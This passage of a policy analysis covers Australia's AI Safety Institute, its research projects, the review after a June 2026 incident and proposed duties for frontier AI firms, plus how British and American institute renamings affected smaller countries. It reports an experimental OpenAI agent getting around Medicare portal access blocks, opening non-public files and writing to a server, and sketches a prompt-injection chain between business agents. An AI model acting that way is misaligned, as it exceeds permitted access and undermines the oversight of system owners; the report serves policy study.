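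In the speech, Charlton urged the government to get ahead of such behaviour while it was "still confined to the testing lab". Charlton could not have known that OpenAI's agent had already entered an Australian government system on 18 June, because the company did not tell the government until September.

### Staff, methods and research

Kate Conroy leads the institute. Professor Paul Salmon, whom Charlton described as a leading expert, was due to start in July as its safety science research lead. The team also includes people who have worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind, though Charlton did not say how many.

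Britain has influenced the institute through methods as well as staff. According to Charlton, Australia's agreements with the British and Canadian institutes give it access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence on risks. Charlton expected the experience of UK AISI's first years to "flow directly" into the Australian institute. Reusing a test that already works is much less work for a small team than designing one.

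Charlton also cited UK AISI's research agenda of May 2025 as a guide to shared problems. In the speech, Charlton named five of its six areas and left out criminal misuse, the one most closely connected with the British change of name. Charlton may have just been shortening the list, but the five areas named would have suited an institute for "safety" as well as one for "security".

The Australian institute began testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. Charlton told the forum that it was already "inside the engine rooms" of frontier AI, a strong description given how little he said about the tests. In the speech, he did not name the models, the partners or the risks under test, or say whether the testers had access to anything a paying customer could not use.

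One research project, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, concerns what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared this to city traffic, where every driver can obey the rules and still end up in a jam. Similarly, businesses' agents may cause harm together even when no single company has done anything wrong or can see the whole system.

The project also studies how malicious instructions, deceptive information and ordinary mistakes spread from agent to agent. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction in a supplier's catalogue. The supplier's agent would read it and send a false invoice to a customer's agent, which would pay because the invoice came from a trusted partner. Testing either agent alone might miss this, since the customer's agent never sees the attacker's text. The earlier Singaporean and South Korean study of data leaks did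 not cover this problem because it tested one agent at a time. The Australian project will first produce a framework for understanding these risks, which is meant to support later tests.

The second project is about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. CSIRO leads it, with support from the Australian institute and British partners. It studies how people can oversee and verify capable systems at scale. One person can check a short answer from a chatbot, but cannot follow thousands of agents that each take hundreds of steps, some in code that few people could review quickly. In July, Charlton expected results later in 2026.

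Both projects suit an institute that may not get early access to models. Researchers can study interactions between agents using public models, and they can work on oversight methods without the newest system. The government cannot use either project to assess how dangerous an unreleased model is.

### The Medicare incident

EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes an incident on 18 June 2026 involving an experimental OpenAI model. OpenAI used the model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with data on Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its access, the model got around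 the blocks and opened both public and non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

The agent reached three other systems that month, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had not authorised the agent's actions and had found no evidence of access to medical records. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said no personal details seemed to have been taken, and called the incident "minor" in terms of privacy but still serious.

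The delay afterwards caused at least as much concern. OpenAI became aware of the incident in August and notified the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, 12 weeks after the agent's access. Services Australia passed the message to ASD's cyber security centre on 15 September, nearly 13 weeks after the access. Most of that time passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, so avoiding the delay would have required earlier detection as well as faster notification.

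Three days after that referral, ASD's head complained to a parliamentary inquiry about having to rely on the media and voluntary conversations. OpenAI published an apology on 29 September and admitted it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to the inquiry.

Officials described the incident in the language of both safety and security. The *Terms of Reference* published by the prime minister's department (PM&C) on 24 September describe a model undertaking "mis-aligned activity" that resulted in a "cyber incident". No criminal had directed the agent, so it was not misuse in the usual sense, but the agency defending the system faced much the same problem as after an intrusion by a person. An institute that worked only on safety, or only on security, would have had a reason to investigate.

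### The review and its 18 recommendations

The prime minister's department ran a rapid review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, ASD, Services Australia and the Australian AISI. The terms of reference covered whether Australia's laws, reporting rules and information-sharing arrangements could cope with a cyber incident involving AI, what AI companies should have to tell the government, and whether existing offences and penalties were a sufficient deterrent. The institute had been publicly at work for only a few months when it took part in this review, whose scope went well beyond technical testing.

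On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations address what went wrong. Several are ordinary cyber defence measures, such as better baseline protection, AI training for agency staff and fewer government systems open to the internet. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans were to report by the end of 2026 on how AI might affect the hazards those plans cover.

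The recommendations on AI companies are more cautious than the headlines suggested. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The next is to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet about near misses, the events from which a safety institute could learn with the least harm.

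Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider changes to criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. Another is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Nobody seems to have intended harm in the June incident, and the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over it.

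The review also recommended that the Australian AISI consider what capacity it needs for technical research and evaluation. It further recommended encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. Their presence could help the institute build that capacity, since people who know how to test frontier models are scarce.

### Six duties and a regulator

On the same day, Albanese went further than the review by announcing legislation that would impose six duties on frontier AI companies, which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models. The duties would apply to any of these companies that wants to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press article *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose significant penalties.

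The table lists each duty, how it might have applied to the June incident and what the law would still have to settle. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed law.

| Proposed duty | Bearing on the June incident | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place at all stages of development and deployment | The model was in internal use, so a rule for released products alone would have missed it | Which controls are enough |
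| Identify and manage serious risks from models | OpenAI might have had to assess what an agent with fewer safeguards could do online | What counts as serious |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | OpenAI knew in August and wrote on 10 September | The deadline, and how small an incident qualifies |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Uncertain, because the model was experimental | Who evaluates, which models, and whether before release |
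| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Outsiders could have compared OpenAI's conduct with its stated rules | How much detail to publish |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | None directly | Who updates them, and how often |

The duty to allow evaluation matters most to the institute. It could make the institute less dependent on developers' goodwill, particularly if "independent" evaluators include the government's own. If companies may choose a private testing firm, the institute might receive only a report and never test the model itself. It would need enough expertise to judge the firm's tests, which is easier than running them but still hard for a small team.

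White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the institute on technical oversight, which suggests that the institute would stay an adviser. In July Charlton had said that the institute works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself", but at that time the government planned to rely on existing agencies. Australia seems likely to separate testing from enforcement, which the European Union's AI Office combines, so that the institute can keep exchanging methods with foreign partners and companies while the regulator issues penalties.

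The division may not fully reassure developers. A company that voluntarily lets the institute examine a model will want to know whether the results could reach the regulator. If so, the company may share less than it does now, but withholding the results would deprive the regulator of its best source of technical evidence. The review's proposed protections for disclosure might ease this difficulty for incidents, but evaluations would probably need their own rules.

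Albanese had planned legislation before the government knew about the incident. On 15 July, he announced a new Office of AI and signalled that access to the Australian market would come with conditions, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. The office was to draft national standards. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton presented these in *AI in Australia's interests* as building on the government's expectations for data centres. Australia's move towards regulation therefore predates the incident, which more plausibly explains the emphasis on rapid notification and why the government announced a dedicated regulator when it did.

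The timing of the bill is not firm. In July the government expected to introduce it in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. In November Reuters also gave 2027, while EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date. Both accounts could be right if the government has a year in mind but no exact date. Ministers said only that they had begun work on the review's recommendations. Until parliament passes a law, a frontier company such as OpenAI would have none of the six new duties.

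### How the United States might respond

The duties would apply mainly to American companies, and CAISI has instructions to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Of the policies Singapore, India and Australia have announced, the Australian proposal is the clearest test of how CAISI will carry out that instruction.

American officials could object that companies would face penalties in a fairly small market, and perhaps criminal liability, for the behaviour of models they had not released there. Companies might also have to let a foreign evaluator examine unreleased systems, and they could not legally comply under an American order like the one of June 2026.

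It is harder to argue that notification is unnecessary, because Australia learned about unauthorised access to its own systems from an email to a public mailbox, and American agencies issued guidance on control incidents in October. CAISI also evaluates unreleased models, though under voluntary agreements. Its staff could accept the technical purpose of the Australian duties and still object to the penalties.

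Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) and the reports by White and Bot Mutiny do not mention an American response. This is weak evidence of Washington's position, since all three were published on 10 November, the day of the announcement, when there was no bill to object to. Technology relations between Australia and the US were already under more scrutiny after the Medicare incident, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

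A dispute is more likely in trade or technology negotiations than in the Network, whose members discuss measurement methods. Australia's National AI Plan records an agreement with the US to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI and quantum technology. The deal could make CAISI the Australian institute's formal partner, as the earlier deals did for the institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, but American officials could also use the talks to ask for weaker regulatory duties in return.

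## How much of this the British and American change explains

Commentators disagree about how the British and American changes affected institutes in other countries. Some think the smaller institutes lost help they needed, some think they gained an opportunity, and some think little changed beyond the names. Few of these commentators wrote specifically about Singapore, India or Australia, so applying their arguments there requires inference. These views lead to different predictions, though, so the order of events, the reasons officials gave, and the experience of Canada, South Korea and France all help to test them.

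### Whether the smaller institutes lost options

Rachovitsa (2025) argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain's turn away from safety left a "serious gap" in international policymaking and in the scientific assessment of risk. When the UK renamed its institute, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that a range of harms to people and society might go unaddressed (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Carvao (2025) sees the US institute's new name, CAISI, as a sign of a deeper change from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

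For the smaller institutes to have lost options as a result, three premises have to hold:

1. They relied on Britain and the US for tests, expertise or access to models.
2. Britain and the US narrowed what they worked on.
3. The smaller institutes had used the abandoned work, or would have used it, and could not easily get it elsewhere.

If all three are true, joint projects should have lapsed after February or June 2025, or the smaller institutes should have dropped subjects for lack of a partner. Their officials might also have complained.

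The second premise is the weakest in Britain's case. UK AISI's research on loss of control has grown since the renaming, although Meyer wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI escaping human control. Its research agenda also names societal resilience and human influence as areas of work, although Rachovitsa wrote nine months after Meyer that the agenda left little room for them and that UK AISI and CAISI now dealt only with security risks. Rachovitsa has better evidence that the vocabulary changed. UK AISI removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" from its public materials, and NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with CAISI.

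The third premise is wrong for bias, which neither institute had worked on much. It is more plausible for American help with joint testing. Rachovitsa points out that the US did not take part in the Network's second and third exercises, though its absence from the second is poor evidence because that exercise came before Lutnick's announcement. The US had led the 2024 pilot with Britain and Singapore, however, and searches turned up no Network exercise that it has led since. Singapore therefore lost an active partner in joint testing, although it continued with others and did not visibly drop a project.

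In February 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute in the US, raised a different concern, that officials might use "security" to justify superficial checks that cleared AI systems for defence use before they were ready. A smaller institute that copied such checks would copy their faults too. UK AISI's published work shows little sign of superficial checks, since it has reported alignment failures in a leading American company's model, but outsiders cannot judge its classified work for the defence ministry.

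The best evidence that the new emphasis spread comes from Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of South Korea's institute. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Kim said in October 2025 that the leading institutes were moving from theoretical threats posed by the underlying models to security risks such as malicious use. Kim had attended the Network's meetings and so was well placed to know. But the remark does not show that the other institutes were following Britain and the US.

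### Whether they gained room to lead

Rachovitsa ends by asking whether other states will step up. A commentator on the Australian site hey.paris gave a partial answer, arguing that Australia needed a niche, perhaps in methods suited to countries that import their AI. The commentator suggested that Australia's institute could test how well systems handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules. Searches found nobody who made the full argument that the British and American changes opened the way for smaller institutes to lead on languages, deployed systems and social harms.

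That argument is right only if the larger institutes had covered these subjects and then dropped them. If so, the smaller institutes' work on them should have begun or grown after February 2025, and the evidence would be stronger if officials had mentioned the gap.

The British and American change came too late to explain the other institutes' work on languages. Neither the British nor the American institute had a mandate to look for failures in less-used languages, so neither could have stopped doing that work. Singapore and Japan published their ten-language test before Britain renamed its institute, and India had already said that its research would use Indian datasets. France was doing similar work. In an interview around the time of the February 2025 summit, Fabien Le Voyer of Inria, France's computer science research institute, described plans to rank models on French-language tests,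 with questions drawn from the baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam (Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025)). Governments probably test in their own languages because they cannot expect anyone else to do it.

Bias is a better test, because Britain explicitly dropped it. Singapore would have been expected to expand its work on bias if this had created an opening, but IMDA changed the subject of its red-teaming challenge from bias to data leaks. India's guidelines and Australia's remit both include fairness, but searches found no statement from either government attributing this to Britain's withdrawal. The smaller institutes do lead in some of these areas, but mostly not because of the British and American change.

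The American change may have created a different opening, for a neutral country to test American and Chinese AI systems. The US and China might find it hard to inspect each other's systems, and some people have suggested that a third country or an international body could do it. South Korea wants that role, according to Kim Dong-won's (2026) ZDNet Korea news article *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*. CAISI's duty to promote American dominance of AI standards makes it less credible as a neutral judge, which strengthens the case for using another country or body. Singapore could make a similar offer, since it already brings Chinese and American developers together. But rivalry between the two powers would have created much of this demand anyway, and a neutral country would still need staff and access to the systems.

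### Whether the change mattered little

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation described CAISI as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". On the British renaming, Carson said that the name might change but the work had to go on, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. The second remark was more a hope than a finding, and Carson made both within days of the announcements, before either body had done much under its new name.

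A week after the British renaming, the South Korean official Kim Myuhng-joo said that the Network was in less danger than it appeared, because it had held all its planned events in Paris and agreed to meet again in Vancouver (Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says*). The Network met in Vancouver in July, and its members agreed to keep working together despite their governments' differences.

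The argument that the change mattered little also depends on three premises: the larger institutes continued their work, that work still reached their partners, and domestic policy determined the rest of what the smaller institutes did. If all three are true, the smaller institutes' programmes should look much the same before and after 2025, and their governments should give domestic reasons for any changes.

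The weakest premise is that the work still reached partners on the same terms. American technology deals with Britain and Japan in late 2025 kept the institutes' partnerships but "refocused" them on innovation or adoption. The change to the Network's name is even stronger evidence against it. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that members in Vancouver discussed a new name following the British and American changes, but did not approve one because some members objected. Rachovitsa attributes the proposal to the US and the UK. Five months later, the members dropped "safety" from the name.

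Two members that had renamed their own institutes proposed that the Network change its name too, and it eventually took one without "safety" in it. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, although nobody seems to have published who objected or why they gave way. The renaming is the best-documented effect of the change on other countries, but it affected a shared name and mission statement rather than any member's tests.

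The evidence supports the premise that domestic policy shaped the three institutes. Singapore's commercial interests, India's federated design and Australia's promise in Seoul all predate Britain's renaming of its institute. American policy did not determine Australian policy either, since Australia's planned duties for frontier companies directly contradict what CAISI is supposed to promote abroad.

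### Canada, South Korea and France

Canada and South Korea set up their institutes in November 2024 and kept "Safety" in their names. If the word made much difference to an institute's work, their work should have become less like that of the British and American institutes after 2025.

Canada moved closer to Britain in July 2025, when its institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, joined UK AISI in funding alignment research (Government of Canada, 2025). The Canadian institute pledged $1 million, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. One would not expect from Rachovitsa's argument that a mid-sized partner would gain a project on frontier risk from the British institute five months after that institute became a "security" institute.

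Canada's example also shows that an institute's name is a poor guide to national policy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, justifies the institute by citing the need for public trust in AI. In another set of talking points, the department put Canadian infrastructure, Canadian AI companies and faster adoption first. Singapore and Australia have similarly combined a "safety" institute with a growth policy.

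South Korea's institute had a commercial purpose from the start. At its opening, its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, promised that Korean AI companies would face no obstacles when they expanded abroad, and called the institute a collaborative institution rather than a regulator (The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). Yet its evaluators test whether models can help with hacking or give out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get around the models' safeguards. UK AISI tests for the same things under the heading of security. The Korean institute has also agreed to map AI risks to national security with IST, an American security think tank.

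Canada and South Korea have also found other partners, and they signed an agreement with each other in July 2026 (Khan's *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (2026)). In June, South Korea's institute became the fourth to reach an agreement with OpenAI, after those of the US, the UK and Japan (IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026)), so keeping "Safety" in its name clearly did not deter the company. The institute and OpenAI plan to develop an assessment framework that reflects the Korean language and social context.

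France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Britain renamed its institute. The French measurement laboratory LNE, one of INESIA's four members, was already using that English name on 10 February (LNE, 2025). Le Voyer said the members had been working together on these topics for more than a year. CFG dates a forerunner, the AI Evaluation Center run by LNE and Inria, to July 2024.

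The French name therefore cannot be a response to Kyle's announcement. French officials might have heard of the British plan in advance, but searches found no sign of this, and they had their own reasons for the name. France's secretariat for defence and national security co-directs INESIA, and the national cyber security agency is a member. The word *sécurité* can also mean either "safety" or "security", so the French had less of a choice to make than the English translation implies.

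INESIA's work is also broader than the English word "security" suggests. Le Voyer explained that the institute also supports the EU's AI Act, which covers many systems that are neither generative nor advanced. The French case shows that a government could adopt the language of security without copying Britain and still keep a wide remit, though other governments may still have copied Britain afterwards.

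### Summits, budgets and cyber-capable models

The international summits had begun to turn towards growth before either institute changed. Neuillé (2025) published a preview of the Paris summit, *From Safety To Action*, nine days before the British renaming. At the summit, US vice president JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, argues that the summit had raised doubts about the British institute's relevance. If so, the same change in political mood may have affected the British name, the Network's vocabulary and the Indian summit's agenda, and some of what looks like British influence may come from that change instead. The summits explain the language of growth well, but they don't explain why Britain expanded its work on loss of control while the US left the subject out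 of CAISI's tasks.

Small budgets also predate the British and American change. In November 2024 the director of South Korea's institute was already comparing its staff with the 130 at Britain's. In September 2026 a member of parliament, Lee Jeong-heon, released figures showing that only six people at the Korean institute did technical evaluations. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reports that they had five servers, two of them rented, which Lee's office considered too few to test the largest models properly. The institute's budget for the year was 8.9 billion won, against about 121.6 billion for UK AISI and 23.2 billion for CAISI.

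A lack of money probably has less effect on which risks an institute tests for than on how thoroughly it can test for them. The Korean institute tests for frontier risks with six people. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre has had about US$7 million a year, based on CFG's figure of US$37 million for its five-year grant. That is roughly comparable with the Korean budget, although the centre also has other duties. Singapore's concentration on languages and products therefore looks at least partly like a choice.

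Cyber-capable models are the most convincing explanation for much of what happened in 2026. Governments with no reason to follow Britain reacted to Anthropic's Mythos within weeks. That April, a French official advisory council, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, published a note on what such models meant for cyber security (*IA et cybersécurité*, 2026), and India's cyber agency issued its own advisory. But Mythos came too late to explain the shift that Kim Myuhng-joo described in October 2025, or why Japan's ruling party proposed that December to double the Japanese institute's staff to 60 and strengthen its cyber evaluations, according to a document from Japan's Cabinet Office.

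Earlier improvements in AI could explain both. According to hey.paris, UK AISI found that models' success rate on cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The British and American emphasis on national security also predates the 2025 change. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (January 2024) described the two countries' approach to frontier models as centred on national security.

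The table lists several developments alongside these possible causes. "Likely" means the dates fit and a connection is plausible. "No" means the dates rule out an influence or no sign of one was found.

| Development | Date | British change | American change | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's multilingual tests | Results by 10 February 2025 | No | No | Regional languages |
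| India's plan to use local datasets | 30 January 2025 | No | No | National AI policy |
| "Security" in the French name | 31 January 2025 | No | No | Role of French security agencies |
| "Safety" dropped from the Network's name | Discussed July 2025, agreed December | Likely | Likely | Summits' turn to growth |
| "Refocused" American partnerships | September–October 2025 | No | Likely | US trade policy |
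| "Safety and security" in the UK–Australia agreement | May 2026 | Likely | No | Cyber-capable models |
| Loss of foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | No | No | US export powers |
| Australia's planned duties for AI companies | July–November 2026 | No | No | Domestic policy and the Medicare incident |

### The British effect and the American effect

Rachovitsa treats the two changes as one policy that Britain and the US pursued together, and Meyer saw the British renaming as part of a strategy of following Trump. The timing only partly supports this. Britain renamed its institute almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one, so it cannot have copied CAISI, but ministers may well have wanted to please the new administration. Both countries had refused to sign the Paris declaration in the week of the British renaming. The two governments may have shared a motive,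 but their changes left their partners in different positions.

Other countries still wanted to work with Britain. Japan's ruling party took UK AISI as its benchmark ten months after the renaming. In September 2026 Kim Myuhng-joo said that Britain led the world in evaluation and that South Korea was trying to catch up. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain's continued spending on its institute could be read as defending what the Bletchley summit began. The main effects of the British change on Singapore, India and Australia were therefore small: no prospect of British help with bias, more opportunity to work with Britain on crime and cyberattacks, and some new wording in agreements.

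The effect of the American change on the smaller institutes is harder to measure because they had fewer ties with the US institute to lose. Searches found no bilateral agreement between the US institute and any of the three before June 2025, so Lutnick's announcement could not have ended one. But the announcement gave CAISI a reason to oppose a partner's government, which matters most to Australia because it plans to regulate American companies.

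The American change may also serve as a warning to other institutes. The commentator on hey.paris argued that the US institute had collapsed because it existed at the executive's discretion, and that Australia's needed a basis in law. "Collapsed" overstates what happened, since the US institute went on to complete more than 40 evaluations, but depending on the executive is a real weakness. In both the US and the UK, a minister changed the institute's mandate with an announcement. Lee wants South Korea to write its institute's independence into law, with control over its own budget and hiring, though Lee's stated reasons are recruitment and independent testing, not events in Washington.
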